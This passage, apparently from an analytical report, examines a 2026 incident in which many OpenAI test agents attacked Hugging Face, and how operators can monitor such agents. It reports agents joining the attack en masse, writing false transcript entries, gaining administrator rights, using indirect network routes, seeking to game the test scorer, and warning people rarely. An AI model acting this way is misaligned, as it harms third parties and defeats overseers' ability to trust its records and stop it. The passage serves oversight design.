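How much to trust such a monitor depends on what it claims. When it reports a finding, it can cite the passage, and a person can check it in minutes. The investigators could also check some of its other work. The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so the model helped estimate them. OpenAI then supplied the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates were accurate to within a few minutes.

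A model's report that it found nothing is much harder to check than a report that it found something. In one search, investigators used a model to look for agents that had tried to warn people about the attack. It found only three to six that had considered doing so, and none that had done it. If the model had missed or withheld a warning, no one would have known. Operators can reduce this risk by having unrelated models search the same transcripts, and by planting known examples to see whether the monitor reports them.

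If the search was right, the result also counts against any plan that relies on agents to report each other. PeerReview, the accountability system described earlier, needs only one honest witness for each dishonest component. But of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. Many recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and at least one refused to take part. Others raised concerns with the group instead of a person. When so many agents run on the same model, seven randomly chosen witnesses may provide little more protection than one.

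### Records the agents cannot reach

The operator can also keep records that don't depend on an agent's transcript. A network log records which machine contacted which address, when, and how much data it sent. If the log is written by a separate system that agents can't access, a false transcript entry doesn't change it. The operator would then have reason to investigate a connection to Hugging Face that appears in the log but not in the transcript.

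The incident offers some support for this. A network monitoring tool raised the 27 June alert two weeks before the attack, without anyone having to read a transcript.

Records can also end up where agents can change them. By 19 July agents had administrator rights on the machines that held the message board, so they could probably have deleted or changed messages. OpenAI did not copy the board until the next day. The investigators think it unlikely that agents altered the board, partly because they had little reason to. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's account of how it reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the attackers. The company worked from logs on a machine that the agents had been using, so the agents might have been able to change those records too.

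Making such logs tamper-evident would reveal later changes, but not entries that were false from the start, like those in the 96 transcripts. The system that writes the log therefore has to observe the agent's actions directly instead of relying on the agent's report.

The log should also identify each agent. Many of OpenAI's agents shared the same credentials for one internal service, which made it harder to tell from that service's records which agent did what. OpenAI stopped giving these credentials to new agents in early July.

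Network logs also don't show everything agents do. Encryption usually hides the content of messages, and traffic that passes through a permitted service can look like ordinary use. OpenAI reports that its agents used such indirect routes. Comparing the logs of several services would help, but it would require more storage and produce more false alarms.

Action logs also don't record agents' motives. In the account that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to their test. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, had the model classify the main aims of 100 agents that joined at the peak of the attack. It classified about 60 per cent as mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked and roughly 30 per cent as mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' transcripts. The researchers did not check these classifications closely,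 and many agents had both aims. Still, the difference matters for prevention, because hiding the solutions better would not have deterred an agent that wanted to study the scorer.

### What OpenAI has changed

CyberScoop reports that OpenAI will restrict network access during tests, isolate risky projects, monitor its models' reasoning more closely and alert staff to problems within 30 minutes. OpenAI's technical report adds that the new design uses several independent safeguards in case agents take over any single machine or service. These plans are sensible responses to what went wrong, but OpenAI has yet to show how well they work. A faster alert helps only if the person who receives it has the authority to stop the run and a clear rule for when to do so, which was the weak point on 27 June.

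Closer monitoring of reasoning also depends on agents continuing to reason openly. In July they showed no sign of trying to disguise their reasoning, even while they tampered with other parts of their records. Wijk and colleagues are not sure why, but suggest that the models may never have learned to write their reasoning with a scorer in mind, because OpenAI tries to avoid training them on it. If OpenAI rewarded or penalised models for what its monitors find there, the models might learn to write reasoning that looks harmless, and the operator would lose its best evidence about why an agent acted as it did.
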